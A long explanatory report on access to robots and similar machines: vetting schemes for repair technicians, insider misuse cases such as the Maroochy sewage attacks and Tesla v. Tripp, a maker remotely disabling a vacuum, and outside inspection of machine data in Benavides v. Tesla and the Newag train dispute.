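Makers have good reason to worry about theft, because a tool that resets a remote lock is useful to thieves as well as mechanics. In 2022 CNN reported that Russian troops had taken farm machines worth nearly $5 million from a John Deere dealer in Melitopol, Ukraine, and shipped some to Chechnya, where the thieves found that the machines had been locked remotely. The Deere order goes further than the practice for cars, since it lets every owner and independent workshop reset locks without a background check.

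### Cost, delay and monopoly

The repairers' evidence on cost is fairly strong. Deere's own analysis found "substantial" differences between dealers' and independents' labour rates, and Wiens and colleagues cite a Massachusetts figure of 36% for cars. A dealer who knows the machine may finish sooner, so a lower hourly rate does not always mean a lower bill, but competition would still let the owner compare dealers with independents.

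Waiting for a repair can cost an owner more than the labour. A farmer whose combine stops during harvest may lose part of the crop, and a warehouse with one failed robot may miss deliveries until a technician arrives. Local repairers can shorten the wait, but only if they can get the parts they need.

The complaint against Deere quotes an executive explaining that when a machine comes to a dealer, "we can control the parts going on the machine". This is direct evidence of a commercial motive, but it does not prove that every restriction has the same purpose. A practical way to test a restriction is to ask whether it still makes sense when a dealer and an independent workshop have done identical work. Parts pairing fails this test when the maker's server rejects a correctly calibrated scanner only because an independent workshop fitted it.

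### Vetting car mechanics in Europe

Some repairs let a technician start a vehicle without its key. As a compromise, the car trade opens these jobs to outsiders whom an independent body has checked. In Europe the scheme is called SERMI, after "security-related repair and maintenance information". A 2021 EU regulation set its rules, which cover functions such as keys, immobilizers and anti-theft tracking. Ordinary repairs do not require this check.

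1. **Application.** An independent workshop applies to an accredited assessment body in its country. It also names the employees who will do security-related work, and each of them needs personal approval.
2. **Checks.** The assessment body confirms that the workshop is a genuine business in the vehicle trade and has liability insurance. It checks the applicants' identity, employment and criminal records, and it can inspect the premises.
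3. **Credential.** A separate organization, the trust centre, issues each approved employee a personal digital certificate.
4. **Use.** The employee presents the certificate on the carmaker's website. The carmaker's system asks the trust centre whether it is still valid before it releases the code or software.
5. **Renewal and withdrawal.** Approval lasts five years. The assessment body can withdraw it earlier, for example after misuse, and the trust centre then cancels the certificate so that the next login fails.

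The carmaker does not choose who gets a certificate, so it cannot use the scheme to exclude a competitor. It still learns who requested a code for which vehicle, so the police have a lead if that vehicle is stolen.

SERMI checks employees' criminal records to screen out likely car thieves. It does not test whether they can repair cars well. A criminal record is only a rough guide to whether someone will steal a car, so the check may exclude a skilled mechanic with an old conviction and will pass a thief who has never been caught.

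### The American registry

The United States has a similar scheme, though it is not based on a comparable federal law. The National Automotive Service Task Force (NASTF), a non-profit in which carmakers and repair businesses cooperate, runs a registry of "vehicle security professionals". Locksmiths and technicians apply as individuals. They must pass a criminal background check and supply proof of identity, a business licence, insurance and, where the state requires one, a locksmith's licence.

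NASTF then gives the applicant a registry identity and a protected login, which participating carmakers accept on their websites. The technician can use the login to obtain a key code or reset an immobilizer. Before doing so, the technician must check the customer's identity and right to the vehicle, complete a form and keep it in case of an audit. Technicians must renew their registration regularly, and NASTF can suspend or revoke it if they break the rules.

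The form matters because a background check on the technician does not establish whether the customer owns the car. The form serves the same purpose as the owner's consent under the Deere order, or the lookup that should link a cloud account to one robot. A robot scheme would need to check both the technician's background and the customer's ownership, since an honest technician may be working for someone who has stolen the robot.

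### Aircraft mechanics

Aviation regulators vet outside mechanics for skill. In the United States, an applicant for a mechanic's certificate from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) must be at least 18 and have either graduated from an approved school or worked on aircraft. The minimum work experience is 18 months for a rating on airframes or engines and 30 months for both. The applicant then takes written, oral and practical tests.

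An FAA mechanic certificate does not expire, but a mechanic needs at least six months of relevant experience in the previous two years to keep using it. Mechanics may not approve a type of work they have never done unless they first show that they can do it. Major repairs generally need a further approval from someone with an inspection authorization or from an approved repair station. The FAA can suspend or revoke a certificate, and the mechanic can appeal.

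After each job, the mechanic enters a description of the work, the date, a signature and a certificate number in the aircraft's records. The entry counts as approval to return the aircraft to service, but only with respect to that work. It includes the mechanic's name, which the draft European standard for machinery logs does not require. Aircraft manufacturers must make maintenance instructions available to anyone who has to follow them, including mechanics outside the manufacturer's network.

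Aviation therefore undermines the claim that only the maker's own technicians can safely repair a dangerous machine. But its system is expensive because it relies on schools, examiners, inspectors and a regulator with power over every civil aircraft. Few legislators would set up all of that for robot vacuum cleaners.

### Applying these schemes to robots

The amount of vetting should depend on the job more than on the robot. For the warehouse robot, a sensible division might look like this:

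| Job | Check on the technician | Check on the result |
|---|---|---|
| Read fault codes, replace a wheel | Owner's permission | Ordinary inspection |
| Install the maker's signed software | Personal login and owner's permission | Signature and self-test |
| Replace and calibrate a safety scanner | Proof of training | Test of every protective zone |
| Reset an anti-theft lock | Background check and proof of ownership | Record of the person and the robot |

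Repairers would need proof of training for more of these jobs on a surgical robot than on a household robot. Changing a wheel should not require a criminal record check. If makers applied the strictest check to every job, vetting would become another way to keep independent repairers out.

SERMI's separation of roles would work well for robots. One body checks the technician, another issues the credential, and the maker's system only verifies that the credential is valid. A robot technician could hold one certificate that many makers accept, instead of the dozen logins that car mechanics complain about. The FAA's rule on unfamiliar work would also suit robots, because repairing robot vacuums does not prepare a technician to calibrate a welding arm.

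Withdrawing a credential is harder when repair tools work offline. SERMI can withdraw one quickly because the technician has to visit the carmaker's website for each code. But repairers want offline tools, and Deere has to provide them by the end of 2026. A robot in a field without reception cannot check with a trust centre whether a certificate is still valid. Certificates that expire after a week would reduce the problem, though a dismissed technician could still use one until it expired.

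Money and legal authority are the larger obstacles. EU law obliges carmakers to accept SERMI certificates, and American carmakers have a long-standing arrangement with the repair trade. No comparable duty covers robot makers in general, and a small manufacturer may be unable to afford a connection to a registry. A scheme could start with machines such as warehouse vehicles and factory arms, which are already common and come from several makers with the same customers.

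Vetting also happens before the work, so it cannot guarantee how someone will behave later. A technician who passes every check may still, two years later, lend their certificate to a colleague, copy a customer's maps or raise a robot's speed limit as a favour to the site manager.

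## Misuse by people who hold valid access

An engineer who raises a robot's speed limit as a favour to the site manager doesn't have to bypass any check. Authentication succeeds because the login is genuine, and authorization succeeds because changing the speed is part of the engineer's job. The change is wrong because of its purpose or because it doesn't suit the site, and a password, fingerprint or certificate carries no information about either.

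An insider is someone who misuses access they were validly given. Narrower roles limit the damage one insider can do, but somebody has to be able to change a robot's speed cap, and that person can always set it unsafely. Stolen credentials make insiders harder to identify, because a thief with an engineer's password leaves the same log entries as the engineer. Investigators therefore have to rule out theft before they blame the account's owner. Fortune reports that 67% of organizations that had suffered cloud attacks cited credential theft.

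### Types of insider

| Position | Typical access | Particular difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Owner's staff | Logins, keys and physical access at one site | They need this access every day |
| Former staff | Accounts, shared passwords or remote connections that nobody closed | The site may not know what they kept |
| Contractors and integrators | Administrator passwords and configuration tools, often for several customers | The owner does not hire, supervise or dismiss them |
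| Maker's engineers and remote operators | The cloud service, the update system and sometimes live control | One account may reach every connected robot |

Most recent court cases concern ordinary company networks. A judge sentenced the developer Davis Lu to four years in prison in August 2025 for deploying destructive code on his former employer's network, according to the U.S. Department of Justice. Daniel Rhyne, an infrastructure engineer, attacked an industrial company's network, deleting administrators' accounts, resetting hundreds of passwords and demanding 20 bitcoin to spare the servers (Townsend, 2026, *Insider Cyber Extortion Plot Against Industrial Firm Lands Engineer in Prison*). He pleaded guilty in April 2026 and received 32 months in prison, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Former Employee of National Industrial Company Pleads Guilty* (2026).

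There appears to be no publicly confirmed case from 2025 or 2026 of an employee or contractor sabotaging a deployed robot. An outsider revealed the exposure of 7,000 Romo vacuum cleaners. The closest case to insider misuse is one owner's account of a vacuum cleaner that he believes its maker disabled.

This scarcity of public reports is only weak evidence that such sabotage is rare. Companies have little reason to publicize an attack by their own staff, and without a detailed log they may mistake sabotage for a fault, as technicians in Australia did in 2000.

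### The Maroochy sewage attacks

Maroochy Shire, in Queensland, had 142 sewage pumping stations that communicated with a central computer by radio. A contractor, Hunter Watertech, installed the industrial control system. It was not a robot, but many robot owners depend on contractors in the same way. Vitek Boden had been Hunter Watertech's site supervisor for about two years. He resigned in December 1999 and asked the council for a job, but it turned him down.

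*Malicious Control System Cyber Security Attack Case Study*, by Abrams and Weiss, describes what followed, based largely on court records. From February 2000, pumps failed to run, alarms did not reach the central computer, and stations lost contact with it. Staff at first blamed installation errors, but the settings kept changing even after they reinstalled all the software. A Hunter Watertech employee then recorded the radio traffic and concluded that a person was sending false messages that appeared to come from a pumping station.

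On 23 April police stopped Boden's car and found a laptop, a two-way radio and a control computer that belonged to Hunter Watertech. The attacks had spilled 800,000 litres of raw sewage into parks, rivers and the grounds of a hotel. Boden received a two-year prison sentence in October 2001 and lost his appeal the following March, so the courts have established the central facts.

At trial, Boden argued that malfunctions or mistakes by council employees could have caused some of the messages. Witnesses replied that some suspicious messages came from maintenance staff who had been trying to undo the damage. The court therefore had to distinguish sabotage from repair, but the system had kept too few records for fault-finding or forensic work. An intervention log that named the person responsible for each entry would have made this much easier.

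Idaho National Laboratory's *Precursor Analysis Report* (2022) classes the case as an insider attack, and Abrams and Weiss call Boden an insider "who was never an employee of the organization he attacked". The label is slightly imprecise, because he no longer had anyone's permission by the time of the attacks. He still had the contractor's equipment, however, and according to witnesses he probably knew the system better than the council's own technical staff did.

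Boden's attacks relied on equipment and knowledge rather than a personal login, so closing his account would not have helped. Abrams and Weiss found no security policies at either organization and no sign that the contract covered the contractor's security duties. They recommend holding contractors' employees to the same rules as direct employees. A warehouse could require its integrator to report when an engineer leaves and to recover that engineer's laptop and configuration tools.

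### Tesla's claims of sabotage

On 17 June 2018 Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, told all employees by email that one of them had committed "extensive and damaging sabotage". He was referring to Martin Tripp, a process technician at Tesla's battery factory in Nevada, whom the company sued three days later. Tesla's *Complaint* (2018) concerns the theft and disclosure of data, and does not describe an altered robot or a stopped production line.

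The U.S. District Court for the District of Nevada's *Tesla, Inc. v. Tripp* (2020) shows how much of the original story survived examination.

| Allegation by Musk or Tesla | What became of it |
|---|---|
| Tripp gave confidential data to a reporter | Tripp admitted it |
| He made "direct code changes" to the software that tracks production | The judge called this "perhaps not precisely true", since he had written his own database queries, but accepted the gist |
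| He committed sabotage | The judge treated the word as exaggeration about conduct that could harm Tesla's reputation |
| He put software on three colleagues' computers to keep exporting data and to incriminate them | No trial tested it |
| He cost Tesla about $167 million in share value | The judge rejected it |

Tripp described himself as a whistleblower exposing waste and production delays. One of the articles based on his information reported that new robots at the factory were not yet working.

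The case ended in a settlement in November 2020, so Tesla's claims were not decided at trial. Chiem (2020), in *Ex-Worker To Pay $400K To End Tesla 'Saboteur' Feud*, reports that Tripp agreed to pay $400,000 and did not contest Tesla's claims that he had broken trade secret and computer crime laws. According to Stempel (2020), Tripp also acknowledged that a short seller, an investor who profits when a share price falls, had funded his counterclaims.

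Tripp argued that he could not have broken Nevada's computer crime law because Tesla had let him see the data. The judge refused to dismiss the claim on that ground, since the law also covers unauthorized use. A robot engineer who misuses a valid login could face a similar claim, although the wording of such laws varies.

Tesla's investigators identified Tripp from the production software's audit logs. Logs that help identify a saboteur can also expose an employee who reports a danger, so workers have some reason to distrust detailed logging. A site can reduce this worry by limiting who may search the logs and for what purpose.

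### Named staff and escorts

NIST wrote its control on maintenance personnel, MA-5, for information systems generally, but a robot site could adopt it with few changes. According to Open Security Architecture's *MA-05 Maintenance Personnel*, which reproduces the text, an organization must do three things:

- Keep a list of the people or companies authorized to do maintenance.
- Verify that anyone working without an escort has the required access authorization.
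- Appoint staff with both the authorization and the technical competence to supervise everyone else.

Texas A&M University-Corpus Christi's *MA-5 Maintenance Personnel* (2025) applies these rules to the university's systems and makes each system's owner, or someone the owner designates, responsible for them.

A list of authorized people keeps out a stranger who claims to be there to service the scanner. It doesn't stop a dishonest person on the list, or a colleague who borrows a listed person's login. In an emergency, the only available technician may not be on the list, so the site needs a quick way to add or escort that person.

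An escort can stop a visiting technician from straying beyond the job, but only if the escort understands the work. A security guard might notice that the technician has opened a settings page, but not that a protective zone is now 40 centimetres too short. Requiring the escort to be technically competent is therefore the most useful part of the rule, but also the most expensive, because the site pays two skilled people for one repair. At night, the site may not have a second skilled person available. An escort who colludes with the technician, or trusts them as an old friend, gives little protection.

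For high-impact systems, NIST adds that staff should wipe temporary memory and remove or disconnect permanent storage before someone without the necessary clearance starts work. Removing the storage would often make a robot impossible to repair, since the technician needs its stored software to run a test. NIST allows alternative controls in such cases. For example, a warehouse might remove its maps and customer data but leave the control software in place.

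### Temporary credentials

Because makers, integrators and consultants may have to start work with little or no notice, NIST suggests giving them credentials that work once or for a very limited time. A technician who comes to replace a scanner might receive a login that works on one robot for four hours, so a copy of it would be useless the next day.

If a five-hour scanner replacement outlasts the technician's login, the robot is left with a new scanner and no tested protective zones. It should stay parked until someone extends the access, so a person authorized to do so must be on call. Managers who tire of these calls may issue month-long logins, which would remove most of the benefit of limiting access time.

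A technician with short-term access can still do damage before it expires. Two dishonest technicians could share one login, and the log would show only one name. The temporary role should not include permission to create accounts, because a technician could otherwise use four hours of access to set up permanent access.

### Withdrawing access

Prosecutors accused twin brothers of wiping 96 databases of US government information within minutes of being fired from the same company in 2025, according to Ars Technica's *Twin brothers wipe 96 gov't databases minutes after being fired* (2026). A jury convicted one of them, Sohaib Akhter, of charges including conspiracy to commit computer fraud, according to CSO Online's *Fired employee sought AI help to hide deletion* (2026).

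Many American employers therefore close an employee's accounts before telling them they have been dismissed. Ars Technica concedes that this is not humane. An employer could instead close the accounts during the meeting, which is kinder and nearly as safe.

Closing a dismissed worker's account does not always keep that person out. The U.S. Department of Justice describes a contractor who lost his job and got back into the company's network by impersonating another contractor to obtain a login. He reset about 2,500 passwords and caused losses of more than $862,000. A dismissed worker who knows a shared password can get back in without obtaining another login until the site changes the password. If five people know it, the site has to change it for the other four, and a busy manager may put that off until a repair is finished.

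Former workers may also keep a connection that doesn't depend on their account. CyberMaterial's *Former Employee Sabotages Water Facility* (2023) reports charges against Rambler Gallo, who worked for a contractor at a California water treatment plant. Prosecutors alleged that he installed remote access software while working there and used it after resigning in January 2021. The allegations suggest that when a contractor leaves, a site should check for remote connections as well as delete the contractor's login.

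Withdrawing a dismissed engineer's access can take longer when robots are involved. If 30 robots each store their own passwords, someone has to update all 30, including any that are switched off or away for repair. A central login service avoids this but may leave a technician unable to log in when the network fails. Prompt withdrawal can also hamper an emergency repair if the engineer was the only administrator, so the site should already have a second one. Even after access is withdrawn, a sympathetic colleague can let the engineer back in by sharing a password.

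### Separation of duties and two-person approval

Separation of duties divides a risky task so that no single person can complete it. *Towards Efficient and Secure Cloud-Assisted Autonomous Systems* (Ali, Manzoor and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea to machines that cloud services help control. Under its proposal, an engineer may upload a new control policy, the program that determines how the machine acts, but may not approve its deployment. An operator may trigger an emergency fallback but may not modify the cloud code.

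One literature review proposes that access logs preserve the version of each controller, who approved it and which commands followed. The review does not test how well this works with real staff.

In the warehouse, one engineer could propose a speed of 1.8 metres per second, and another could compare it with the scanner's protective zones before approving it. This would catch honest mistakes as well as sabotage. Mistakes are probably much more common, so preventing them may be the better reason for the extra work.

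A rough calculation shows the effect on deliberate misuse. Suppose ten people can change the speed cap, and each has an independent 1% chance of becoming willing to misuse that power in a given year. The chance that at least one does so is

1 − 0.99^10 ≈ 0.096,

or 9.6%. If every change needs two of them, misuse requires at least two willing people, and the chance of having them is

1 − 0.99^10 − 10 × 0.01 × 0.99^9 ≈ 0.0043,

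or about 0.43%. Those two people would also have to find each other.

Requiring a second person to approve each change offers no protection if engineers share their passwords, because one person can then both propose and approve a change. It offers less protection if an engineer who resents the employer persuades a friend to help, because the chances that each will misuse their access are then no longer independent. A more ordinary failure is an approver who clicks "yes" without reading the request. An approver who reports to the engineer making the request may also find it hard to refuse.

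Two-person approval can delay recovery when a robot fails while the second approver is asleep. A sensible emergency rule would let one person stop a robot, slow it down or restore its last approved settings, but require two people to raise its speed or shrink its protective zones. If the site must let one person approve those last two changes alone, the approval could expire after a few hours, and a colleague could review the change the next day.

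An insider with the authority to stop robots could abuse it to halt a whole fleet. The site might therefore require two people to approve a remote command that stops every robot, except in an emergency. Anyone could still press the stop button on an individual robot. Makers need similar limits on their own engineers, such as splitting the signing key for software updates so that no engineer can sign one alone.

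### When a maker disables a customer's robot

Harishankar Narayanan, an engineer, noticed that his $300 iLife A11 vacuum cleaner was constantly sending data to its maker. He blocked the servers that collected the data but not those that supplied updates, and a few days later the vacuum stopped working. According to Tom's Hardware's *Manufacturer issues remote kill command to disable smart vacuum*, it ran normally at the service centre and then failed again at home. After this happened several times, the centre refused further repairs because the warranty had expired.

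Narayanan took the vacuum apart. In its logs he found a shutdown command timestamped at the time of the failure, and when he reversed the command, the vacuum worked again. Polskie Radio reports that he also found a program for full remote control, which he believes the maker could use to switch the vacuum off.

All of this comes from the owner, and Tom's Hardware does not report a reply from the maker. The matching times are fair evidence that a command stopped the vacuum, but they don't show who sent it or why. 80 Level's *Programmer Discovers His Smart Vacuum Was Spying on Him* leaves open whether staff or an automated script shut the vacuum down. A script might classify any vacuum as faulty when it stops reporting, without anyone having decided to punish this customer.

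A company that disables a robot passes the identity checks because it controls the service that runs them. Whether it is abusing its access depends on whether it has the authority to send the command, and there are reasonable arguments that it may. If a maker learns that a battery can catch fire, a remote shutdown protects people faster than a letter to owners. Remote locks also make stolen machines less useful, as they did with John Deere equipment stolen from Ukraine. A company that leases robots may reserve the right to stop them when a customer does not pay.

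One Tom's Hardware reader similarly defended data collection, arguing that it lets a maker that may be liable for injuries check that its robot is operating safely. Another replied that the robot could store such data in its own memory. Narayanan later ran his vacuum without the maker's servers, which suggests it did not need them to clean.

On the owner's side, someone who has bought a robot can reasonably expect it to keep working after they make a lawful change to their own network. 80 Level reports that the maker had disclosed that the A11 maps homes, but not what types of data it shared or that the maker could disable it. Without that disclosure, buyers could hardly have agreed to let the maker disable their robots.

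Safety is also a poor explanation for what Narayanan describes. If the vacuum had been dangerous, the service centre should have kept it or warned him, but its technicians restarted it and sent it back several times.

A maker can reasonably refuse to provide cloud features to a robot that no longer sends the data those features need. But preventing the robot from starting requires a stronger reason, such as danger, theft or a contract term that the buyer knowingly accepted. If Narayanan's account is complete, the maker had none of these, and its conduct was closer to abusing its access than to exercising a supplier's right. The maker's account could change that judgement.

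A maker's employee who disables a critic's robot against company policy is an insider in the ordinary sense. The owner may not be able to tell this from an official decision, because both commands come from the same service. Makers therefore have good reason to require two people's approval for a remote shutdown and to record the grounds for it. The ability to shut down robots remotely also partly supports the US government's fears about foreign makers, though domestic makers can have it too.

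Before buying, a warehouse can ask for a contract that lists the grounds for a remote shutdown, the notice the maker must give and how the warehouse can challenge the decision. Except in an emergency, the shutdown should take effect only once the robot has parked, since one that stops in an aisle with a 900 kg load can block an exit. For a surgical robot, the maker should have to wait until the operation is over.

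Narayanan could reverse the shutdown only because the vacuum had a maintenance connection with no password. An intruder with physical access could have used the same connection. A maker would have good security reasons to lock it, but that would also have stopped the owner from finding and undoing the command.

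## Locking robots for safety and opening them to inspection

The controls that keep intruders out of a robot also keep out people who need to check what it did. After a death, the police, the victim's family and the court may all want the robot's records, and a researcher may want to check the maker's description of its software. If only the maker's tools can read the records, everyone else has to rely on the maker to report what they contain, even though the maker is often the defendant.

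Better security can make outside inspection harder. In *Tesla said it didn't have key data in a fatal crash*, Thadani and Siddiqui describe an outside expert who found missing data from a fatal Tesla crash. He told them that Tesla has since tightened access to such data and that he could not recover it from a similar crash today.

### The missing data in Benavides v. Tesla

On the evening of 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S through Key Largo, Florida, using Autopilot, which can steer and control speed but requires an attentive driver. He dropped his phone and bent down to look for it. According to Insurance Journal (2026), the car went through an intersection at about 62 mph (100 km/h). It hit a parked Chevrolet Tahoe and the couple standing beside it, killing Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, and severely injuring her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

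The engineer Philip Koopman explains in Insurance Journal's *Digging Into Tesla’s Liability in Crash Case* (2025) that after a crash, a Tesla sends some of its operating data to the company. The most useful data are the camera and sensor records, which Tesla can use to make a video of what the car's software detected and where it planned to drive.

The police could not read this package because, according to *Paint It Black* (Kushner, 2026), only Tesla could decode its format. In June 2019 a Florida Highway Patrol investigator took the car's computers to a Tesla service centre, where a technician told him the file was corrupted. The technician later swore that he had never switched on the computer that held the package, but Tesla withdrew this testimony after finding evidence against it. The investigator closed his case without the data.

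Benavides's family sued Tesla in 2021 and Angulo sued in 2022. From May 2023 they asked Tesla for the crash data and video. The US District Court for the Southern District of Florida's *Sealed Order on Motion for Rule 37 Sanctions* (2025) records that Tesla said it had searched its servers and that the car had never sent the complete package. In August 2024 the plaintiffs obtained the car's computers, which the Highway Patrol had kept for five years, and both sides inspected them that October. The plaintiffs' experts then recovered the complete package, along with evidence that the car had sent it to Tesla after the crash.

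Tesla now accepted that it had had the data all along. Its lawyer told Thadani and Siddiqui that the company had been "clumsy" but had done nothing improper. An Autopilot manager testified that somebody at Tesla had probably deleted the company's copy, most likely while deleting a large batch of files. This is hard to reconcile with the court's statement that the package was on Tesla's servers throughout, and the public record does not fully explain the discrepancy.

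The plaintiffs asked Judge Beth Bloom to rule against Tesla without a trial, or at least to treat the car's defect as proved. She refused in April 2025. She found that Tesla had been negligent, but she was not persuaded that it had deliberately withheld the data or tried to destroy it. The plaintiffs also had the data three months before the trial, so the delay had lost them time and money but had not damaged their case. She ordered Tesla to pay their costs for obtaining and testing the data.

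In a different lawsuit, a Florida state judge found in October 2025 that Tesla had wilfully disregarded orders to produce evidence. Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict* wrongly attributes that harsher finding to this case. CleanTechnica (2025) reports that Tesla produced 123,000 pages in the other lawsuit in July 2025, almost two years after the first order.

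### What the recovered data could settle

Both sides used the recovered data at trial. In the video, the car's software detected a vehicle about 170 feet away and a pedestrian about 116 feet away. At 62 mph a car travels about 91 feet per second, so these detections came roughly 1.9 and 1.3 seconds before impact. The plaintiffs also said the radar detected the Tahoe from more than 350 feet away, or more than 3.8 seconds before impact.

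Braking hard, at 7.5 metres per second squared, a car needs about 168 feet to stop from that speed. It could have stopped easily if it had braked at 350 feet, but only barely if it had braked at the 170-foot detection. The argument therefore depends on which detection should have triggered the brakes, and whether braking for an object outside the lane would have caused too many false alarms. Tesla argued from the same video that an attentive driver would have had time to react. The jury could check both accounts against the recorded data, although the data did not establish who was at fault.

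### The verdict and the appeal

On 1 August 2025 the jury assigned 33% of the fault to Tesla and 67% to McGee, who had settled separately. Tesla's share of the compensation was about $43 million, and the jury added $200 million in punitive damages.

Tesla asked the judge to set the verdict aside, order a new trial or change the award. According to Fortune (2025), it argued that the evidence about missing data was "highly prejudicial but irrelevant". The concern is reasonable, because how a company searched its servers in 2023 does not show whether its car was defective in 2019. A person familiar with the case told Thadani and Siddiqui that the dispute over the missing data probably significantly affected the verdict.

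However, the jury had other grounds for its decision. According to Marquette University Law School's *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla* (2025), the main design-defect claims were that Tesla failed to restrict Autopilot to suitable roads and did too little to check that drivers were paying attention. In February 2026 Judge Bloom upheld the verdict, writing that the evidence "more than supports" it.

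Tesla has appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, a federal appeals court. In July 2026 several business groups backed Tesla in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026). They argue that no car in 2019 could have prevented the crash and that such verdicts discourage safety features. The attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia also want the court to reverse the verdict or, failing that, limit punitive damages to three times Tesla's share of the compensation. That limit would reduce the total from $243 million to about $170 million. The Chamber's case page, *Benavides v. Tesla Inc* (2026), lists the appeal as pending, and there appears to have been no ruling by early December 2026.

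### The Newag trains in Poland

The dispute over the Impuls, a passenger train made by the Polish manufacturer Newag, raises the same question as deployed robots about who may examine a machine's software. A train is only an analogue for a robot, since it has a driver and comes under railway law.

An independent workshop, Serwis Pojazdów Szynowych (SPS), serviced Impuls trains for a regional railway and found that they would not start afterwards. RailTarget reports that Newag, the manufacturer, attributed this to a "safety system", which 20,000 pages of documentation did not mention. SPS faced contractual penalties of several thousand zloty a day, so it hired Dragon Sector, a group of Polish security researchers.

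In December 2023 the researchers reported that the trains' control software contained code that could stop a train after it had stood at a rival's workshop. Newag denied installing any function that limits a train's operation or restricts who may service it. It also questioned whether the trains were safe after the researchers' work. Railway Technology quotes the researchers' reply that they were "100% confident" in their analysis and that the trains still ran on their original software.

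Newag sued SPS and Dragon Sector in Warsaw for defamation and copyright infringement, according to *Litigation over IT scandal involving Newag trains begins* (Krechetov and Savenkova, 2024). The copyright case, in which Newag demanded almost six million zloty (about €1.4 million), opened on 28 August 2024. *Newag admits* (Woźniak) reports that the company acknowledged that the researchers had not modified the software. This acknowledgement weakens the safety objection but does not settle who wrote the disputed code.

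No judgment appears to have been published yet. Railway News' *Hacked Polish Trains* (2025), last updated in May 2026, still describes a legal dispute.

EU copyright law may help the workshop. In 2021 the EU's Court of Justice ruled in *Top System* that a lawful buyer may decompile a program (translate it back into a form people can study) to correct errors, including by disabling a function. The Polish court may therefore have to decide whether a lock that works as its programmer intended is an "error".

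In both cases, outsiders could inspect the machine only because someone other than the maker had it. The Highway Patrol had kept the Tesla's computers, and the railway had handed its trains to SPS. A warehouse that leases its robots might return a damaged one to the maker the next day and lose the chance for an outside inspection.

### Authorities' access to source code

In the EU, market surveillance authorities, the national bodies that check whether products comply with the law, have the broadest powers. Article 10 of the Machinery Regulation requires a manufacturer to give a national authority the source code or programming logic in its technical documentation if the authority makes a reasoned request and needs it to check compliance with the safety requirements.

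The EU's market surveillance regulation also lets authorities demand access to a product's embedded software when they need it to assess compliance. They can inspect premises without notice, buy samples under a cover identity and reverse-engineer those samples. An authority that distrusts a robot maker's answers could therefore buy one of the maker's robots and examine its software.

The robot runs a translated version of its source code, so an authority that reads the source must also establish that the two correspond. It can build the program from the source and compare the result's fingerprint with that of the file on the robot. If the maker did not keep the exact tools and settings it used, the fingerprints may differ even if the maker is honest. Source code also reveals little about a learned model and does not show what happened in a particular accident.

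These powers may also create difficulties for whoever modifies a robot. A warehouse operator that becomes a manufacturer by substantially modifying a robot takes on the documentation duties, but may never have seen the original maker's source code. An injured worker can complain to an authority but has no right under these rules to read the code.

### Crash investigators and the UK inspectors

In the United States, the National Transportation Safety Board can inspect and test wreckage and demand records, but it investigates only a small share of road crashes. The federal road safety agency can demand data from carmakers. After an accident with a warehouse robot, workplace safety inspectors can enter the site, question people and demand documents. They may still need the maker's help to interpret the robot's data, as the police did in Key Largo.

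The UK Parliament's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* (2024) provides for specialist inspectors whose main purpose is to understand and reduce the risks of automated vehicles. Establishing blame or liability is not part of that purpose, so engineers may speak more freely to them, though a family seeking compensation will still need to go to court.

Section 63 of the UK Act lets an inspector require anyone to provide information or items, or forbid them to "access, disturb, move or alter" anything the inspector specifies. In a case like Benavides, an inspector could have ordered the carmaker to leave the damaged computer alone and preserve the copy on its servers. The Act's provisions on information notices will also allow officials to investigate how or why an automated vehicle committed a traffic offence.

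Ministers have not yet brought into force the provisions on inspectors' purpose and information notices. The UK government's *Developing the Automated Vehicles Regulatory Framework*, a call for evidence on how to apply the Act, includes a section on incident investigation. The inspectors' remit covers authorized automated vehicles on roads in Great Britain, not robots in warehouses, hospitals or homes.

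### What people can demand in a lawsuit

A person who sues in the United States can use discovery, the stage before trial when each side must give the other relevant evidence. The judge can limit who sees trade secrets and can punish a party that disobeys. But discovery depends on the maker searching its own records properly, and in Benavides only evidence from the car's own computer showed that the search had failed.

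The EU's new product liability directive is stricter when a manufacturer fails to produce evidence. If an injured person presents a plausible claim, a court can order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence. If the manufacturer does not, the court must presume that the product was defective unless the manufacturer proves otherwise. Judge Bloom declined to treat the defect as proved partly because she did not find bad faith. The directive's presumption does not require bad faith, so a manufacturer that carelessly fails to produce evidence could fare worse under it. The directive applies only to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026.

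### Copyright exemptions for research and repair

American copyright law generally prohibits people from bypassing a digital lock on software, even in a machine they own. Government investigators have a permanent exception. Every three years the Librarian of Congress, on the advice of the Copyright Office, also grants exemptions for particular uses. The current ones date from October 2024, and three kinds matter for robots.

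| Purpose | Machines | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Good-faith security research | Any lawfully acquired device | Research on somebody else's server needs its owner's or operator's permission |
| Diagnosis, maintenance and repair | Vehicles, farm machines, consumer devices and medical devices | Probably excludes factory arms and warehouse robots |
| Access to operational data | Vehicles, vessels and farm machines | Only for owners, lessees and people acting for them |

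The first exemption allows a researcher to examine a robot vacuum cleaner they have bought, but not to test the maker's cloud service without permission. The flaws that exposed other people's Romo and Shark vacuums were in cloud services, so the exemption gives the least protection to research on the systems that had those flaws.

The exemption for testing and correcting security flaws is also a poor fit for accident investigation, because a robot that brakes too late may have no such flaw. The exemption for operational data fits better, but it covers only vehicles, and an injured pedestrian rarely owns the vehicle that hit them.

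In 2024 the Librarian of Congress considered a wider repair exemption for commercial and industrial equipment but granted one only for retail food-preparation machines. A restaurant can therefore bypass the lock on its ice-cream machine to repair it, while a factory probably has no equivalent exemption for a robot arm.

The exemptions do not protect anyone from claims under computer crime law or a contract. They also do not allow anyone to sell tools for bypassing locks, so an owner without technical skills may find the right hard to use.

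The current exemptions expire in October 2027 unless the next round renews them. In the previous round, petitions for new exemptions were due about fourteen months before the rules took effect. If the next round follows a similar timetable, the deadline to request a 2027 exemption for industrial robots has already passed.

### The case for keeping robots locked

The most obvious reason to lock a robot is to prevent tampering. A connection that lets an investigator change a robot's settings could also let an intruder change them. This is a good argument against giving investigators administrator passwords, but a much weaker one against letting them copy a log.

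Privacy deserves more weight. A household robot may hold video of children and a plan of the home, and a delivery robot may record thousands of passers-by who have nothing to do with an accident. An investigator may need only the ten seconds before a collision, so a law that gave access to everything would go too far. But owners should not always be able to refuse access, since an owner who caused an injury would have a reason to do so.

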